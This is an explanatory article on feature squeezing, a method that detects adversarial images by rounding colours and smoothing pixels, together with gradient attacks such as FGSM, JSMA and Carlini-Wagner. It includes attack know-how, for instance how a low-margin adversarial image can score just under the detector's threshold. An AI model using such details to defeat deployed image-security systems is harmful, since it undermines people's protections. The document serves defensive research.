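# Feature squeezing: detecting adversarial images by colour bit-depth reduction and smoothing, and the attacks that defeat such detectors

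## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

Feature squeezing is a method for detecting adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier get them wrong. The method runs the classifier on an image and on one or more "squeezed" copies. A squeezer is a fixed operation that removes detail, for instance by rounding the colours to fewer levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together. Squeezing usually changes the prediction little on an ordinary photograph but often changes it a great deal on an adversarial example, so the method flags an image when the change is large.

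Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing* and tested it against eleven attacks. Their detector caught about 98% of the successful adversarial examples on a set of handwritten digits and about 85% on two sets of colour images, while wrongly flagging around 5% of legitimate images. These are good results, given that the squeezers need no training and the classifier is left unchanged. But all the attacks were static, meaning that they targeted the classifier and took no account of the detector. Xu and colleagues wrote that robustness against adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, needed further study. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten detectors they examined, which did not include feature squeezing. It therefore remains to be settled how well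 a high detection rate against static attacks predicts the rate against adaptive ones, both for feature squeezing and for related detectors.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number per class. These raw outputs are the logits, usually written Z(x) for an image x. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

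softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Raising the first logit to 15 increases its probability to 0.99999. Leads of 12 and 20 both give probabilities close to 1, even though the logits are far apart. Attackers use this difference between logits and probabilities, as described below.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, a property now known as transferability. An adversarial example is untargeted if any wrong label will do. It is targeted, and harder to produce, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as 6 for an image of a 7.

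"Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature uses several. Take a greyscale image of four pixels, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and change those pixels by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. The size of the change, or distortion, is then:

- 2 in the L0 norm, which counts the pixels that changed;
- 0.7 in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes;
- 0.5 in the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.09 + 0.16);
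- 0.4 in the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

A change can be small in one norm and large in another. Shifting all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.01 each gives an L-infinity distortion of only 0.01 and an L2 distortion of 0.28, but the largest possible L0 distortion. No norm matches human perception well, and a defence that copes with small changes in one norm may do nothing against small changes in another. Feature squeezing also uses the L1 norm to measure the difference between two lists of class probabilities.

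Three image datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. Most of these experiments use a version of ImageNet with 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The attacks

All the attacks below use gradients. An attacker computes how the network's error would change if the image's pixels changed, then alters the pixels accordingly. Training uses the same kind of computation to adjust the network's weights.

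**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step. If J is the error that training minimises and y the correct label, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The attack shifts every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why this works. The model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε, with each shift matching the sign of its weight, moves the total by ε·m·n. The effect grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a shift of 0.007 in each one moves the sum by over 1,000 times the average weight. In their tests on MNIST, an ε of 0.25 raised the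 error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced **BIM**, also called I-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step many times with a small step size α. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow changes in the gradient that a single large step would miss. In Xu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, FGSM fooled the classifier on 46% of images and BIM on 91%, with the same maximum change per pixel.

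*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change that alters an image's label, whereas FGSM fixes the size of the change in advance. For a two-class linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is exactly −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂². A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, takes that step, and repeats until the label flips. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image past the boundary. The attack is untargeted, and its changes were about five times smaller on average than those of FGSM. Because the image ends up only just past the boundary, a small further disturbance may well restore the original label.

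*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. It computes how each pixel affects each class's score and picks the pair that would most raise the target class's score while lowering the others. It changes that pair sharply, often all the way to black or white, then repeats the process. On MNIST, the attack reached its target 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the pixels on average. JSMA leaves isolated specks, whereas FGSM makes faint changes across the whole image, so a squeezer that removes one kind of change may not remove the other.

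**The Carlini-Wagner attacks.** These are the ones that matter most for what follows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the search for a targeted adversarial example as an optimisation problem. In the L2 version, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where, for a target class t,

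f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes. The constant c balances the two. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search reaches the wrong label without keeping the change small, so the attack chooses c by binary search. Using logits rather than probabilities helps because probabilities barely change around a confidently classified image, which leaves the search with almost no slope to follow.

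Kappa (κ) is the confidence margin. Once the target class's logit exceeds every other class's by κ, f reaches its minimum of −κ. A bigger lead can't reduce it further, so the optimisation then reduces the distance term, which moves the image back towards the original. At κ = 0 the target class barely wins. At κ = 10 its logit must lead by at least 10, so the network gives it at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability of any other class, but this requires a larger change to the image.

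In return, the attacker gets adversarial examples that are more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ of about 20. An example with a wide margin will plausibly also survive the modest change a squeezer makes to an image, but a test on a second network does not establish this. Values of κ are also hard to compare across classifiers, because some networks produce much larger logits than others.

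The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, freezing a pixel that contributes little each time, until it can freeze no more. The L-infinity version penalises any pixel change above a ceiling and keeps lowering the ceiling. On ImageNet, it could produce any label the attacker wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Rounding the result to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file weakens such small changes a little, and Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to repair the damage with an extra search. One of the two main kinds of squeezer rounds pixel values much more coarsely.

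### Why researchers turned to detection

The first defences tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly, and most did badly. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of another, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attacks then succeeded against it on every image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an arms race in which defensive distillation lasted less than a year and other researchers defeated several newer defences shortly after a leading conference had accepted them. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, was a partial exception. A strong version helped a great deal on MNIST and less on CIFAR-10, but required considerable computation.

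Detection is a less demanding goal than correct classification, because the system only has to recognise that an input is suspicious and decline to answer, without recovering the right label. Xu and colleagues gave practical reasons to want a detector even alongside a good classifier. A drone that detects a suspicious input can fly back to base. The operator of an online service can identify and block a client that sends such inputs. Someone trying to get malware past a filter may need only one success but will probably fail many times first, and a detector that flags those failures makes that success less likely.

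They sorted the early detectors into three families:

- *Sample statistics.* These methods ask whether an input looks statistically unlike legitimate data, for example by measuring how far its representation inside the network lies from those of known images. One early test of this kind could only judge large batches of inputs, which makes it useless for stopping a single bad one.
- *Trained detectors.* Here the defender collects adversarial examples and trains a second network, or an extra "adversarial" class in the first, to recognise them. The weakness is overfitting: the detector may learn the marks of the attacks it trained on and miss the rest.
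- *Prediction inconsistency.* These methods obtain several predictions for the same input and look for disagreement. One switches off random parts of the network for each prediction. Another, MagNet, passes the image through a trained filter. Feature squeezing belongs here too, with fixed filters in place of a trained one, and its joint detector acts on the largest disagreement among several squeezers.

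Most such detectors compute a single score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags; it normally excludes attempts that failed to fool the classifier. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. *ROC-AUC* summarises the trade-off as the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random legitimate image.

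ROC-AUC can overstate how useful a detector is, because it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Even a 5% false positive rate is high where attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 85% of them. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 85 adversarial examples and 4,995 legitimate images, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

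The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the wrong label and escape the detector, is the natural measure of an attacker's performance. It should be reported with the amount of distortion, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can get any label.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate depends on both the detector and the attack, so it is important to say what the attacker could do. In their 2017 paper on detectors, Carlini and Wagner separated three cases.

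In the static case, the attacker is called *zero-knowledge* because they do not know that a detector exists, though they usually have complete access to the classifier, including its weights. Static attacks range from weak ones such as FGSM to strong ones such as a Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ. A detector that fails against a static attack also fails against better-informed attackers, who can run the same attack. Passing this minimum test shows only that adversarial examples made by those particular attacks, at those settings, differ from legitimate images in a way the detector can pick up. They may not have to differ in that way, because nothing in the attacks rewarded avoiding it.

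A *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and builds an adaptive attack. The attacker usually writes a new objective that falls only when the image both fools the classifier and evades the detector, then minimises it as before. If this works at small distortion, the detector adds little security against anyone who knows about it. If it fails, the detector may be sound, or the attacker may have picked a poor objective. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was. As with classifiers, an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof. Still, repeated failures of adaptive attacks by skilled people who wanted to succeed are decent evidence of robustness, and much better evidence than a high score against static attacks.

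A *limited-knowledge* attacker, who falls between the zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge cases, knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks the trained detector itself and the exact training data. In the standard test, the attacker trains a stand-in on similar data, uses full access to it to make images that defeat it, and tries those images on the real system. This relies on transferability. The test is worth running only for a detector that withstood the zero-knowledge attack but failed against the perfect-knowledge one, since in the other cases the answer is already known. It measures how much protection the defender gets from keeping the parameters secret. Secrecy probably adds little protection to the basic version of feature squeezing, because the squeezers are standard image operations with no trained weights. An attacker who knows the method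 has to guess only which squeezers the defender chose, their settings, and the threshold.

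## How the feature-squeezing detector works

For each image that arrives, the joint detector of Xu and colleagues:

1. runs the classifier on the image as it is and keeps the class probabilities;
2. makes one squeezed copy with each squeezer and runs the same classifier on every copy;
3. measures how far each of these predictions lies from the prediction on the original;
4. flags the image if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

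If no distance exceeds the threshold, the system returns the classifier's prediction on the original image, so a legitimate image that passes gets the same label it would have got without the detector. With three squeezers, the classifier must run four times per image, which is the main source of overhead.

Classifying only the squeezed copy would take less computation, but Xu and colleagues advised against it. In their example, every pixel of an image is either 0.499 or 0.501. People see plain grey, but rounding each pixel to black or white produces whatever picture the attacker chose. If that picture is a digit, a system that classified only the squeezed copy would report a digit that nobody can see in the original. Comparing the predictions for the original and the squeezed copy should catch this trick, because the classifier is unlikely to give the same prediction for a grey square and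 a clear digit.

### Rounding the colours

Bit depth is the number of binary digits that store a pixel's brightness. An ordinary greyscale image uses 8 bits, which allow 2⁸ = 256 levels, and an ordinary colour image uses 8 bits for each of red, green and blue. To reduce the depth to i bits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the squeezer computes

x′ = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

The squeezer multiplies each pixel value so that the allowed levels fall on whole numbers, rounds the result, and divides by the same multiplier to restore the scale. At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so a pixel of 0.6 becomes 4.2, which rounds to 4 and is divided by 7 to give about 0.571. At 1 bit the multiplier is 1, so pixels below 0.5 turn black and those above 0.5 turn white. On colour images, the squeezer processes each of the three channels separately.

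On handwritten digits, 1-bit rounding removes even fairly large changes. Xu and colleagues pointed out that if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3, a pixel that began below 0.2 stays below 0.5 and rounds to 0, and a pixel that began above 0.8 still rounds to 1. For example, pixels with values of 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 1, each pushed 0.3 towards grey, become 0.3, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.7. These round to 0, 0, 1 and 1, as the originals do.

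The attack survives squeezing where the original pixel was grey. A pixel of 0.4 on the edge of a pen stroke rounds to 0, but if the attacker raises it to 0.7, it rounds to 1, so squeezing enlarges the change from 0.3 to 1. This does limited harm on MNIST because most of each image is black background or nearly white ink.

Rounding to 1 bit also has little effect on legitimate digits, lowering the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' MNIST classifier only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Accuracy on colour photographs falls much more. In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 92.57% of ordinary images. Its accuracy was 91.76% at 5 bits, 82.27% at 3 bits and 34.40% at 1 bit. Retraining the network on 1-bit images raised this last figure to only 77.00%, and retraining gives up the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. The final detectors for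 colour images therefore round to 5 bits.

Rounding to 5 bits has a quite different effect on an attack. Xu and colleagues did not give the following calculation, but it needs only the formula above. The 32 levels lie 1/31, or about 0.032, apart, and the boundaries lie halfway between them, so no pixel is more than about 0.016 from a boundary. Let an attack raise every pixel by 0.008, which is about two steps of an ordinary image file. If the pixel values spread evenly over the scale:

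- about a quarter of the pixels cross a boundary, since 0.008 is a quarter of 0.032;
- each of these pixels moves by a whole level, 0.032, which is about four times the original shift;
- the other three quarters round to the same level as before, so the attack has no effect on them.

Rounding moves a quarter of the pixels four times as far and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change stays the same, but the L2 norm of the change roughly doubles.

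The difference here comes from how pixel values are distributed, not from the number of bits. Rounding removes a change only where pixel values lie far from the rounding boundaries, as black and white lie far from a boundary at 0.5. If MNIST pixels were spread evenly between black and white, a shift of 0.3 would flip about 30% of them by a full 1 at 1-bit depth, so the average change would still be 0.3. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) builds a theory on the observation that pixel values form well-separated clusters on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

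Scattering a change can still undo an attack. The attacker has matched the change at each pixel to the classifier's gradient, and rounding makes that pattern cruder. It also moves every pixel of the underlying photograph by up to 0.016. An image barely past the decision boundary may well fall back across it, but one further past probably won't. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM, an attack works through the weighted sum of many small shifts, and rounding leaves that sum about the same on average. This fits a result that surprised Xu and colleagues. On colour images, their squeezers did worst against FGSM and BIM, two early attacks that make larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

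### Smoothing the pixels

A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2 by 2 window holds four values, so it has two middle ones. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) use the greater of the two in their filter, which they describe in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a short note that followed the first version of the main paper. The pixel being replaced sits at the lower right of the window, and the filter mirrors the image at its edges to fill the parts of the window that fall outside it.

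Suppose a window in a grey area holds 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The filter returns the larger of the two middle values, 0.51. If an attacker turns the 0.51 pixel white, the window holds 0.49, 0.50, 0.52 and 1, and the filter returns 0.52. The pixel changed by 0.49, but the filter's output changed by only 0.01. Rounding would leave the pixel white, because pure white is an allowed level at every bit depth. JSMA and the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack make this kind of change.

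The median filter offers no such protection against small changes to many pixels. If an attack raises some pixels in a uniform area of 0.50 by 0.03 and lowers the rest by 0.03, every window in that area contains only 0.47 and 0.53, so the median must be one of them. After smoothing, every pixel is still 0.03 away from its original value, though some may have switched between 0.47 and 0.53.

Taking the greater middle value happens to suit MNIST, where the digits are white strokes on black. A stroke one pixel wide fills two of the four places in a 2 by 2 window, so the greater middle value is white and the stroke survives, slightly thickened. In a 3 by 3 window, the same stroke fills only three of nine places, so the filter deletes it. But the larger window is better at removing specks, because it can remove up to four white pixels that share a window, whereas two adjacent white pixels survive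 the 2 by 2 filter.

Xu and colleagues' other smoothing method, non-local means, uses similar patches from a wider area. For each small patch p of the image, the filter searches the surroundings for patches q₁, q₂, … that look like it and, as Xu and colleagues wrote it, replaces p with a weighted mean:

p′ = Σᵢ w(p, qᵢ) · qᵢ

The weights add up to 1, and closer matches get larger weights. Suppose an attack raises a pixel in a patch of sky from 0.52 to 0.56. The patch itself gets a weight of 0.4, and two similar patches get 0.3 each. Their values at the same position are 0.52 and 0.53. The smoothed value is 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.53, or about 0.54, which removes roughly half of the change. In practice the attack will have altered the similar patches too, but those changes partly cancel if some raise the value and others lower it.

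The filter has three parameters. A filter written as 13-3-2 in the papers searches an area of 13 by 13 pixels, compares patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and has a strength of 2. A higher strength gives more weight to poorer matches and so blurs the image more.

Non-local means averages only over patches that look alike, so it keeps the edges of objects sharper than the median filter does. On legitimate CIFAR-10 images, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy of 94.84% without squeezing, 91.18% after non-local means (11-3-4) and 89.29% after the 2 by 2 median filter. Non-local means did much worse than the median filter against attacks that change a few pixels, probably because a patch with a bright speck has few good matches, so it keeps most of its own values. Xu and colleagues did not use non-local means on MNIST because a handwritten digit contains few similar patches to average.

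He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained that squeezers are combined because rounding eliminates small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing eliminates large changes to a few. They added that MNIST is particularly well suited to both. Rounding alters its images little because they are already nearly black and white, and smoothing alters them little because they contain large areas of a single shade.

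This division between the squeezers holds better on MNIST than on colour images. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that the 2 by 2 median filter was the best single squeezer for detecting every attack except DeepFool, including attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. The arithmetic above helps explain this. Neither squeezer reliably shrinks such changes on a colour photograph, but the median filter disturbs the photograph more, so it has a better chance of breaking a finely tuned attack. It also disturbs legitimate photographs more, and the detection threshold has to allow for that.

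### From predictions to a score

Let g(x) be the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives for image x. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between two such lists:

score(x, x′) = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ = Σⱼ |g(x)ⱼ − g(x′)ⱼ|

where x′ is the squeezed copy and the sum runs over the classes. The score is 0 if the two predictions are identical. It reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier puts all its probability on one class before squeezing and all of it on another class afterwards. Half the score is the share of the probability that squeezing has moved from some classes to others. Xu and colleagues mentioned other ways to compare two predictions, including the L2 norm and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and chose the L1 norm as a natural measure that turned out to work well.

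The joint detector uses the largest score that any of its squeezers produces:

joint score = max( score(x, x′₁), score(x, x′₂), … )

The following invented numbers show the calculation for two pictures of an airplane, one legitimate and one that an attacker altered so that the classifier labels it a truck. For simplicity, the example has only three classes.

| Picture | Airplane | Truck | Ship | Score |
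|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, original | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | |
| Legitimate, 5-bit | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Legitimate, median | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Legitimate, non-local means | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial, original | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | |
| Adversarial, 5-bit | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, median | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.72 |
| Adversarial, non-local means | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.36 |

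The adversarial picture's score after median smoothing is |0.03 − 0.88| + |0.95 − 0.09| + |0.02 − 0.03| = 1.72. This is the largest of its three scores, so it is also the joint score. The legitimate picture has a joint score of 0.28. The final threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.1402, so the detector flags the adversarial picture and passes the legitimate one.

Taking the maximum makes sense if at least one squeezer is likely to undo any given attack and the defender doesn't know which one. The drawback is that on a legitimate image, the maximum comes from whichever squeezer changed the model's prediction most. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and reported that they could usually find a reasonable trade-off.

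An adversarial image can pass the detector even when squeezing fully corrects the classification. Suppose the classifier gives an adversarial image of an airplane 55% for truck and 45% for airplane, but 100% for airplane after squeezing. The score is |0.45 − 1| + |0.55 − 0| = 1.10. This is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector accepts the image and the system returns "truck". In general, if the right class has probability p before squeezing and 1 afterwards, the score is 2(1 − p). On CIFAR-10, such an image passes whenever the right class had a probability of at least 43% before squeezing.

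Adversarial examples with such narrow margins do occur. In a talk, Xu and colleagues showed an airplane image, altered with JSMA, that the model labelled "automobile" with a probability of only 56.5%. If the remaining 43.5% had all been on airplane, and squeezing had moved all the probability there, the image would have scored 1.13 and passed. Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, seem most likely to produce such examples. An adversarial example with a confidence margin wide enough to survive squeezing scores near 0.

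### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues set the threshold by computing the joint scores of a set of legitimate images and choosing the value that just under 5% of them exceeded. They argued against choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on a mixture of legitimate and adversarial images, because a detector with high accuracy on a balanced mixture may be useless in practice, where most inputs are legitimate and false alarms accumulate.

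This calculation uses no adversarial examples, so the threshold isn't tuned to any attack. But Xu and colleagues chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and settings on each dataset and keeping the one that detected the most adversarial examples across the attacks in their tests. Their choice therefore might not be the best one against other attacks.

| Dataset | Classifier | Squeezers | Threshold | False positive rate on held-out images |
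|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7-layer network | 1-bit, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 5-bit, 2×2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 8.33% |

The false positive rate on ImageNet was well above the 5% target. One likely reason is that few images determined the threshold. In the 2017 workshop version of the paper, Xu and colleagues used 900 legitimate ImageNet photographs and set aside half for validation, so only about 22 images scored above the threshold.

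The threshold for CIFAR-10 is almost 400 times the one for MNIST. On MNIST, squeezing moves less than 0.15% of the probability for 95% of legitimate digits. If a digit's top probability falls from 0.9990 to 0.9975 and the difference goes to other classes, the digit scores 0.0030 and the detector flags it. On CIFAR-10, squeezing has to move 57% of the probability before the detector flags an image.

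The median filter's effect on accuracy explains most of this gap. Smoothing lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 5.55 percentage points, so at least 5.55% of legitimate photographs go from a right label to a wrong one. If the detector flagged every image whose label changed, these images alone would push the false-positive rate above the 5% limit, so the threshold has to be high enough to let some changed labels through. On MNIST the same filter lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, so the threshold can be near zero. A low threshold leaves an attacker much less room, because the detector flags even a slight disagreement between predictions.

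The thresholds for single squeezers show the same trade-off. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.0005 for 1-bit rounding, 0.0029 for the 2 by 2 median filter and 0.0390 for the 3 by 3 one, which fits with the larger window's damage to thin strokes. For a given set of legitimate images, a joint detector can't have a lower threshold than its most destructive squeezer would need alone, because it uses the maximum of the squeezers' scores. The joint detector's MNIST threshold of 0.0029 equals that of the 2 by 2 median filter, so adding the 1-bit squeezer raised the threshold little, if at all.

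Sharing one threshold makes the gentler squeezers less useful than they could be. Rounding to 5 bits barely changes a legitimate photograph, so a score of, say, 0.8 from that squeezer might be quite suspicious, but the joint detector does not flag it because median smoothing often produces such scores on harmless images. Xu and colleagues expected separate thresholds to work better but left them for future work. The shared threshold may also explain why their best ImageNet detector used 5-bit rounding even though 3-bit rounding was better alone, since a harsher squeezer raises the threshold for all the others.

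A defender can also train the filter. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on legitimate images alone. It flagged an input if the rebuilt image differed too much from it, or if the classifier's predictions on the two were too far apart, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike feature squeezing, MagNet then classifies the rebuilt version of any input that passes. Its filter must also be trained for each dataset, which fits it to that kind of image.

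### Earlier versions and later copies

"Feature squeezing" has referred to several detectors, and their thresholds are not interchangeable. The first version of the main paper, from April 2017, did not use non-local means and used a 3 by 3 median filter on MNIST. Its joint score was the largest distance between the predictions for any two of the original, rounded and smoothed images, so it also compared the two squeezed copies with each other, which can raise the score considerably. If the classifier gives two classes 50% each on the original, and one squeezer raises the first class to 90% while the other raises the second to 90%, each squeezed prediction is 0.8 from the original prediction but 1.6 from the other squeezed prediction.

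In that version, Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on a mixture of legitimate and adversarial digits: 0.3076 for 1-bit rounding against FGSM, 0.5503 for median smoothing against JSMA, and 0.3612 for the joint detector against both. The 0.3076 threshold became the best known because He and colleagues applied it to the combined detector they attacked. It is about a hundred times the final MNIST threshold, so it allows far more disagreement between the predictions.

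The note of May 2017 used only the 2 by 2 median filter. Xu and colleagues again chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which were 0.1147 for MNIST and 0.7423 for CIFAR-10. This rule can produce many false positives, as it did on CIFAR-10, where the false positive rate was 20.27%. They attributed this to the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of the legitimate images and gave unstable predictions on many of them. The workshop version later in 2017 already had the final design, with non-local means, comparisons only between the original and each squeezed copy, and thresholds set on legitimate images. The group's public code, *EvadeML-Zoo*, gives the final MNIST detector as its example, with 1-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median smoothing, the L1 distance and a false positive rate of 0.05.

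Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline, but not always in the form of the joint detector. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes the method as one of the best-established detectors that filter an image and compare the predictions. The "feature squeezing" baseline in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2 by 2 median filter, with a threshold set for a false positive rate of 20%, four times the rate that Xu and colleagues allowed.

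## Tests against attacks made without knowledge of the detector

The usually quoted detection rates for feature squeezing come from one experiment, which Xu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018. The attacker had full access to the classifier but ignored the squeezers. For each dataset, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and attacked each one in up to eleven ways. Three attacks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, were untargeted. The other eight were JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks, each run once against the "next" class, numbered one higher than the correct class, and once against the class that the classifier considered least likely.

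Xu and colleagues excluded DeepFool from the MNIST tests because its images were unrecognisable to people, and JSMA from the ImageNet tests because it needed more memory than the test machine had. That left 1,000 adversarial images for MNIST, 1,100 for CIFAR-10 and 900 for ImageNet. They added an equal number of legitimate images to each set, then split it randomly in half, using one half to set the detector's threshold and the other to test it. They also tuned the attacks to produce high-confidence errors, reasoning that a system could easily reject low-confidence ones.

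### How often squeezing restores the right label

The detector relies on squeezing to undo an attack without changing predictions on clean images, so Xu and colleagues measured both effects first. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got only 2% of attacked images right before squeezing. Rounding to 5 bits raised this to 21%, rounding to 4 bits to 45%, non-local means to 53%, and the 2 by 2 median filter to 77%. The classifier gets only 89% of clean images right after smoothing, so the median filter removed most of the damage. On ImageNet, the median filter raised accuracy on attacked images from 3% to 68% and lowered it on clean ones from 69.7% to 65.4%.

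No single squeezer worked against every attack on MNIST. Rounding to 1 bit restored the right label on every image from the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but on none from the L0 version. A 3 by 3 median filter restored the right label on 67% or 59% of the L0 images, depending on the target class, but with this filter the classifier labelled only 14% of the BIM images correctly.

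Xu and colleagues ran a larger test of the Carlini-Wagner attacks in their note of May 2017, attacking 1,000 images per dataset and applying only the 2 by 2 median filter. The success rate of the targeted attacks fell from nearly 100% to below 6%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled between 66% and 71% of the smoothed adversarial images, against 73% of the smoothed legitimate ones, so smoothing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Used as a detector, the filter caught 99.3% of the adversarial images on MNIST, with 1.7% false positives. It caught 95.3% on CIFAR-10, but with a false positive rate of 20% on the note's weaker classifier.

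Xu and colleagues also compared squeezing with adversarial training, using all 10,000 MNIST test images. Against FGSM with an ε of 0.3, an ordinary classifier behind a 1-bit filter was 93.03% accurate, compared with 92.38% for a classifier trained on FGSM examples of the same size. A stronger form of adversarial training, based on BIM with random starting points (an attack known as PGD), was more accurate than the filter at ε values of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, beyond the range used in training, its accuracy fell to 14.84%, while the filter still gave 87.60% and the two together gave 94.21%. Because the filter adds very little computation, this is an impressive result for static attacks on MNIST, but it depends on the dataset's pixels being nearly black and white.

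### What the joint detector caught

The joint detector caught 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet. The false positive rates were about 4%, 5% and 8%, and the ROC-AUC values were 0.994, 0.957 and 0.942. Detection rates varied widely by attack. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the "next" class and the second for the least likely class.

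| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |

Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where 1-bit rounding alone caught 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone caught 83.6%. Adding the other two squeezers raised this by less than one percentage point and required two more runs of the classifier per image. On ImageNet, they added about four points.

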